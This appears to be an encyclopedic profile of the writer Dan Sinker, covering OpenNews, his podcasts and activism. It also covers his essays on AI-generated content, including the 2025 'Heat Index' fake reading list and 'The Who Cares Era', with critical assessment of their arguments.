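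The new OpenNews operated under Community Partners, a non-profit that provides a legal and financial home for other people's projects. Knight gave it $1.1 million for one year and expected it to find other funders after that. SRCCON had raised more than $100,000 from sponsors in 2016, about five times what OpenNews had budgeted for. OpenNews suspended the fellowships to consider the evaluation, and more than 300 people expressed interest in a new version. But as Owens explains in *Celebrating and closing the Knight-Mozilla Fellowship*, nobody would pay for one, and she closed the programme after two years.

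Sinker stepped down at the end of July 2018 and Owens succeeded him. In his farewell post, Sinker wrote that the foundations had created OpenNews to solve a technical problem, but that the people he met through it mostly had other troubles, including low pay, heavy workloads, biased hiring and a newsroom culture he considered "broken", especially for women and people of colour. He was proudest that OpenNews had come to deal with these problems directly. The evaluation partly supports him, since 48 per cent of the technologists surveyed said newsrooms had too few editors qualified to supervise their work, which is a management problem rather than a technical one.

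### Podcasts, essays and a blog

Sinker has not run an organisation of that size since. He later advised the Civic Media Fellowship at the Annenberg Lab in California, and Owens credits Sinker's design for the OpenNews fellowships with shaping it. He has done most of his other work alone or with one or two collaborators.

He started the podcast Says Who while still at OpenNews. In September 2016 he and the novelist Maureen Johnson planned eight episodes, one for each remaining week of the presidential campaign, in which they would talk to the journalists covering it. They kept going after Donald Trump won, and ten years later they still discuss the week's news. The show's home page carries the slogan "it's not a podcast—it's a coping strategy". Rebel Spirit, a documentary series that began in 2024, follows its host, the comedian and writer Akilah Hughes, as she tries to get her old high school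 to, in Sinker's words, "finally defeat the Confederacy".

He also wrote magazine essays, often about his own life. During the pandemic he published several about being a parent, including one for The Atlantic in 2021 that he found especially painful to write. The Atlantic also ran his tribute to the children's entertainer Pee-wee Herman, and he still can't believe it did. For Esquire he wrote about professional wrestling, video calls and, in 2022, the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. He calls the Uvalde essay probably the hardest thing he ever wrote.

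Sinker started blogging again in 2022 to "think out loud" and publish pieces that didn't suit the magazines, including unfinished ideas. In an October 2023 post, he looked back on a lonely year since Elon Musk took over Twitter, where @MayorEmanuel had found its readers. He also published "The Who Cares Era" on the blog in May 2025.

### Fiction, whistles and the Klan

In April 2023 Sinker announced Question Mark, Ohio, a story about a series of disappearances in a fictional town in rural Ohio. He made it with Joe Meno, whose novel had been the first title from Punk Planet Books, and they told it in several media over about a year. Unlike @MayorEmanuel, it did not draw on a real election or Chicago weather.

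Sinker's largest recent project involves 3D-printed whistles. In the autumn of 2025 the federal immigration agency ICE stepped up arrests in Chicago, and people there began blowing whistles to warn their neighbours when agents were nearby. Sinker wrote about the crackdown in October and collected information on alerts and whistles for his readers. Volunteers with 3D printers made whistles and sent them to whoever needed them. In February 2026 Sinker reported that the volunteers, whom he calls "the whistle goblins", had printed and shipped more than half a million. He also explained how to start printing them, much as the "DIY Files" had explained how to lay floor tiles.

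The half-million figure is Sinker's own, but other evidence suggests that whistle printing was a very large effort. Whistle Fish, an art project in Minnesota, is building a sculpture from 10,000 misprinted whistles that volunteers collected. It is much harder to know how often a whistle kept anyone from being detained.

Sinker is writing a book for Haymarket Books about George Dale, an Indiana newspaper editor who fought the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s. In February 2025 he wrote a blog post on the subject, describing how unstoppable the Klan had seemed and the people who opposed it anyway. It became one of his most-read posts.

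## Writing about AI-generated content, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a summer guide with a list of 15 recommended books. The first ten books did not exist, as Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) noted. According to the list, Isabel Allende had written a climate novel called *Tidewater*, and Andy Weir *The Last Algorithm*, about a programmer who discovers that a conscious AI has been secretly influencing world events. The supplement prompted Sinker to write "The Who Cares Era".

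### How "Heat Index" reached print

King Features, a Hearst company that also supplies newspapers with comics and puzzles, sold the section to both papers. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had assembled it in February. He told Beres and Warzel (2025), for *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and had not checked the results. He sent King Features a first draft, which the company apparently accepted without substantive changes. Beres and Warzel also found a quotation from a Cornell food anthropologist who does not seem to exist, and another from a real man whom Buscaglia had credited with a national park job he never held.

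Nobody at the Sun-Times read the section before it ran. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesperson for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed King Features had its own editors. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the section either, although both papers put their names on the cover. Martha Bayne, a former editor at the weekly Chicago Reader, wrote the day after the story broke that this lack of newsroom review is normal in the trade. A newspaper's business side buys finished pages to wrap around advertisements, often under a contract that rules out changes, and sends them to the printer without passing them through the newsroom.

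King Features dropped Buscaglia, saying that he had not disclosed his use of AI. He apologised at length and told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I should have taken more time" (*A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content*, 2025). The Inquirer said the AI material violated its policies. The Sun-Times promised not to charge subscribers for the edition, to label bought-in sections and to hold them to its usual standards. The paper's journalists said in a union statement that they were horrified by "this slop syndication" (reprinted in Miller, *Sun-Times in AI flap*, 2025). "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI-generated content.

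Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, gave the frankest account. In a passage Telander quotes in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, she recalls that when she started the job in 2024, somebody asked whether the paper should keep running these sections. She approved them quickly and "didn't deeply investigate the editions". According to Doug Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, she also wrote that AI had not submitted the stories or printed them, and that "people made choices to allow this to happen".

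### "The Who Cares Era"

Sinker published his essay on 23 May 2025, three days after the story broke. He was most disheartened that "at every step along the way, nobody cared". He discussed in turn the writer, the supplement's editors, the business staff on both sides of the sale, and the people who produced the pages. Since two days passed before anyone found the errors, he concluded that the readers hadn't cared either. He thought the affair was typical of what he called the Who Cares Era, in which "completely disposable things are shoddily produced for people to mostly ignore".

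Sinker put AI at the centre of it. He called AI "a mediocrity machine by default" that pulls everything "toward a mathematical average" and produces work that looks right as long as nobody looks closely. He argued that the rapid growth in chatbot use showed that most people accept work that is merely good enough, because they don't care. But he said he was not "a full-throated hater" and knew people, mostly coders, who did care and had made meaningful things with AI.

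His next example, which doesn't involve AI, is his 2024 negotiation with a big-budget podcast company over a deeply reported series about the multiverse. Over two months the idea shrank into a daily chat show about the internet, and the talks collapsed. He added a similar story from the writer Hanif Abdurraqib, who had made a 90-minute podcast about a Fugees album in 2021 and doubted that anyone would pay for it now. Sinker agreed that nobody was funding such work, "because nobody cares". That is an exaggeration, since his own documentary podcast, Rebel Spirit, had begun only the year before.

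He then turned to the Trump administration, which he considered the worst offender. He accused DOGE, the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk, of cutting government agencies indiscriminately and believing that hastily written AI code could replace civil servants who cared about their work.

In the last example, Sinker was reviewing hundreds of applications for something he does not name, and noticed nearly identical phrasing in dozens of them, even though the questions had asked people to draw on their own experience. He decided that the applicants had given a chatbot their CVs and stories and let it fill in the blanks, and he felt "crushed". He cheered up after reading one application that a person had plainly written, and then another. The essay ends with advice to make something yourself, even if it comes out rough, and to support other people who do the same. Sinker also recommends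 reading paper magazines and leaving the phone in another room while watching something.

### Did nobody care?

Sinker's evidence about readers is weak. He counts two days, from the Sun-Times' Sunday edition to the uproar on Tuesday, 20 May. The Inquirer had printed the section the previous Thursday, so "Heat Index" had been out for five days. The longer gap shows only how long a complaint took to spread, so it doesn't help his case. One commenter on Miller's page had read the insert on Sunday night, thought it sounded like AI, and wondered whether they could tell the difference. Kyle Kingsbury, a subscriber who blogs as aphyr, searched for some of the quotations without finding them, and sent the Sun-Times a long letter asking how anyone could print 64 pages without reading them. He posted the letter on his blog and later added a reply from a professor cited in the section, who denied saying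 the words attributed to him.

Many other subscribers may never have opened the section, but people can ignore a page about hammocks and still care a good deal about the rest of their newspaper. One comment on the same page does support Sinker's argument. The commenter wrote that few people bought the Sun-Times and even fewer read it, so "WHO CARES".

Saying that the writer didn't care is also too simple. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he did his freelance work late at night after a day job, and that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. Thirty years earlier he had edited a small weekly paper near Chicago. He loved that job and had always expected to end his career editing a weekly in a college town in Michigan or Wisconsin. This doesn't excuse sending in a list of books he hadn't looked up, but it suggests that he had once cared very much about newspapers and that the pay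 now on offer covered very little checking.

Bell's admission supports Sinker much better, because she had the authority to ask what was in these sections and didn't. But a phrase of Bayne's fits the case more closely than Sinker's own. Two days before his essay, she blamed "Institutionalized Not Caring", which she saw "from the Oval Office on down". The Sun-Times' own journalists could hardly have cared about pages they didn't know existed. Sinker makes a similar argument and called Bayne's piece the best on the subject, but she also explains how the purchase kept editors away from the text.

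Sinker also uses "not caring" for several different things. Buscaglia was careless, the podcast company may have wanted a cheaper show that more people would hear, and officials who close an agency on purpose care about the result. The phrase makes the essay memorable, but it obscures that these people would need quite different reasons to change.

The dozens of applicants who described their own lives in almost the same words probably used a chatbot, but similar phrasing doesn't prove it, since applicants also copy templates and take the same advice. Sinker could also notice only the clumsy cases, so some of the applicants he praised as human might have used AI and edited the result well.

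Using a chatbot also doesn't show that an applicant was indifferent. A person who badly wants something and doubts their own writing has a good reason to ask for help. After a friend asked how to get people to follow Sinker's advice, a blogger who signs himself marco wrote in *You can’t make anyone care about anything* that some people have to work much harder than others to show care in spelling, grammar or code. He said those who find it easy may have to "meet them where they're at".

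### A mathematical average

The claim about averages is partly right. A chatbot's underlying model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of existing writing, so a vague request tends to produce common ideas in common phrases. The model does not literally compute an average, and detailed instructions can move its output far from the typical answer. Still, the invented books fit Sinker's description fairly well. *The Last Algorithm* is roughly what most people would come up with if asked to quickly make up an Andy Weir novel.

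Filler written by people was already much like this. Bayne, who had a book coming out that summer, wrote that reading lists mostly look and read alike even when people compile them. Large publishers' marketing budgets largely determine which books appear, and a junior editor on a deadline copies the descriptions from the press kit. So comparing "Heat Index" with a good critic's work is a little unfair. Its prose was probably not much worse than that of the supplements it replaced, but recommending books that weren't real was a new problem.

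"Mediocrity machine" has proved a poor description of what AI can do. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, which can't be done by averaging earlier attempts that all failed. But Sinker wrote "by default", and his complaint was mainly about people who use AI quickly and thoughtlessly. A better model might have given Buscaglia 15 real books, but his editors still wouldn't have checked them, and nobody would have found out.

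Nick Heer (2025), in a post also called *The Who Cares Era*, objected to the word "era" and doubted that the feeling was new. He thought one could find similar complaints throughout history about shallow entertainment and art made only to sell. He suggested asking how carelessness creeps in. He allowed that companies' ability to optimise relentlessly for measures of success is fairly recent, but noted that a film built to win awards still has to be good enough to draw an audience.

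Heer's question is more useful than Sinker's label because it has answers. For "Heat Index", they include very low freelance rates and contracts that shut out the newsroom, and may include the buyout a few months earlier in which, according to Bayne, the Sun-Times lost a fifth of its staff. Sinker's only comparisons with an earlier period are Abdurraqib's podcast and his own failed pitch, so he hasn't shown that people care less than they used to. But many people evidently recognised what the essay described, as Belshaw reported that readers were sharing it widely.

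### "Doing The Work"

On 21 December 2025 Sinker wrote about AI again, this time from a writer's perspective. He was about to reach his target of 36 blog posts for the year exactly, although he had barely posted in June or August. He writes rough drafts of most posts by hand. Sinker wrote that the discipline of writing regularly had saved him in a year he described as grinding and sometimes tragic. He offered "a defense" of that work against the rich men selling tools to avoid it. He argued that the frustration, tangents and mistakes of making a thing add up to "something that you miss with a prompt".

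This argument is stronger than the one about mediocrity because it doesn't depend on AI writing badly. If the benefit comes from doing the writing, a machine that wrote better than Sinker still wouldn't provide it. The argument is narrower, though, because it applies to people who want what writing gives them, and much less to someone producing hammock articles at midnight for $15.

In the same post Sinker announced *They Can't Take Us All*, a zine of his favourite pieces from the year, because "digital writing is ephemeral" and he wanted some of it in a form that felt permanent. He printed 400 signed and numbered copies and sold them for $15 each. Sinker says in *They Can't Take Us All zine* that most copies went to preorders. The zine includes "The Who Cares Era" and the essay on George Dale that led to Sinker's book. Its title comes from his posts about ICE in Chicago.

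### Leaving social media

Sinker spent much of the summer of 2026 on the road, where he struggled to get online, and found that he didn't miss social media. When he looked again, it seemed broken. In *What If We Just Stopped?*, published on 23 September, he complains that algorithms reward anger and that people who use the platforms to promote their work can no longer reach an audience. He quotes his friend Akilah Hughes, the host of Rebel Spirit, who had written that "Posting is not fun anymore." He discusses AI only briefly, mentioning bots that bait users and saying that while "AI companies compete to replace us" people need to work out what makes them human. He proposes building things that are "smaller and closer and less visible to everyone", and links to an old tweet to show that he has long said so.

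His evidence is mostly his own experience and that of people he knows. He writes that he can't remember seeing news break on social media in ages. But the "Heat Index" story had broken there sixteen months earlier, when a book podcaster noticed the fake titles and posted about them on Threads, and another user shared them on Bluesky. He also hasn't left social media completely, since his blog still automatically sends each new post to Mastodon and Bluesky.

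His next post was much shorter. In *An Open Letter To The People Writing Lengthy Posts*, Sinker (2026) asked people writing about going back to Twitter a single question: "What the fuck are you doing?"

### The November outages

In mid-November 2026 a series of computer failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States. Sinker was in bed with flu, watching old episodes of *Scrapheap Challenge*, a British television contest in which teams have ten hours to build a working machine out of junk. In *Scrapheap America*, published on 20 November, he blames the failures on "years of mass layoffs followed by AI-exposed security vulnerabilities". He also quotes 404 Media about a national strategy of firing experts and putting AI into everything.

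The companies' and agencies' explanations support only part of this. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected most of them in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Richardson (2026) reported the explanation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.

| System | Stated cause |
|---|---|
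| Microsoft email and office software | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
| FAA network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours | A newly installed router that overwhelmed the network |
| JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) classified network | Routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

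The NSA case fits Sinker's account well. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and the director said some systems failed to restart after staff patched them. Microsoft, however, said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. The Trump administration said it had no indication that the failures were connected.

Layoffs are harder to assess, because a company is unlikely to announce that it fired the people who knew how its systems worked. In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney think that understaffing and technical debt, the problems that build up from quick fixes and missing documentation, are likelier causes than faulty AI-written code. They admit that private companies may never publish the facts. They report that officials eventually blamed the FAA failure on new fibre-optic cable, so even the better-documented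 cases are somewhat unsettled.

The 404 Media article that Sinker quotes is more qualified than the line he took from it. In *Everything*, Koebler (2026) describes the outages as "often not explicitly AI-related", though symptoms of the same general trends, and warns that people tend to connect unrelated failures after a run of them. Sinker does much the same, adding petrol prices, bread and his own bank balance. His main subject was repair, and he said he wasn't writing a post-mortem. He wrote that Americans, like the teams on the programme, could use the scrap to build something different from what had broken.

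Nine days later Sinker published *Offline Sometimes, Gifting All-Time*, a gift guide for people who want to spend less time online. He recommends a typewriter, a cassette player, a gadget that blocks phone apps, a shirt telling people not to talk to its wearer about AI, and a pack of anti-technology stickers by a cartoonist he calls one of "DIY punk's true legends".

Sinker seldom connects his views on AI with his earlier work more directly than that. On his website, he credits Punk Planet with shaping how he has done everything since, but "The Who Cares Era" doesn't mention it. He also doesn't point out that the multiverse, the subject of his rejected podcast, had supplied the ending of @MayorEmanuel, or that he made his exception for careful coders after seven years of running OpenNews. Those links are inferences, as is the one between the 2026 zine and Punk Planet, though that one is fairly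 safe.

Sinker's objections to AI are about the work people make with it and the companies that profit from it. None of these posts discusses AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), catastrophic risk or regulation. None of the titles he lists on his blog, *Unfinished Business*, from May to November 2026 suggests that he wrote about those topics there either. He may have discussed them on his news podcast, Says Who.
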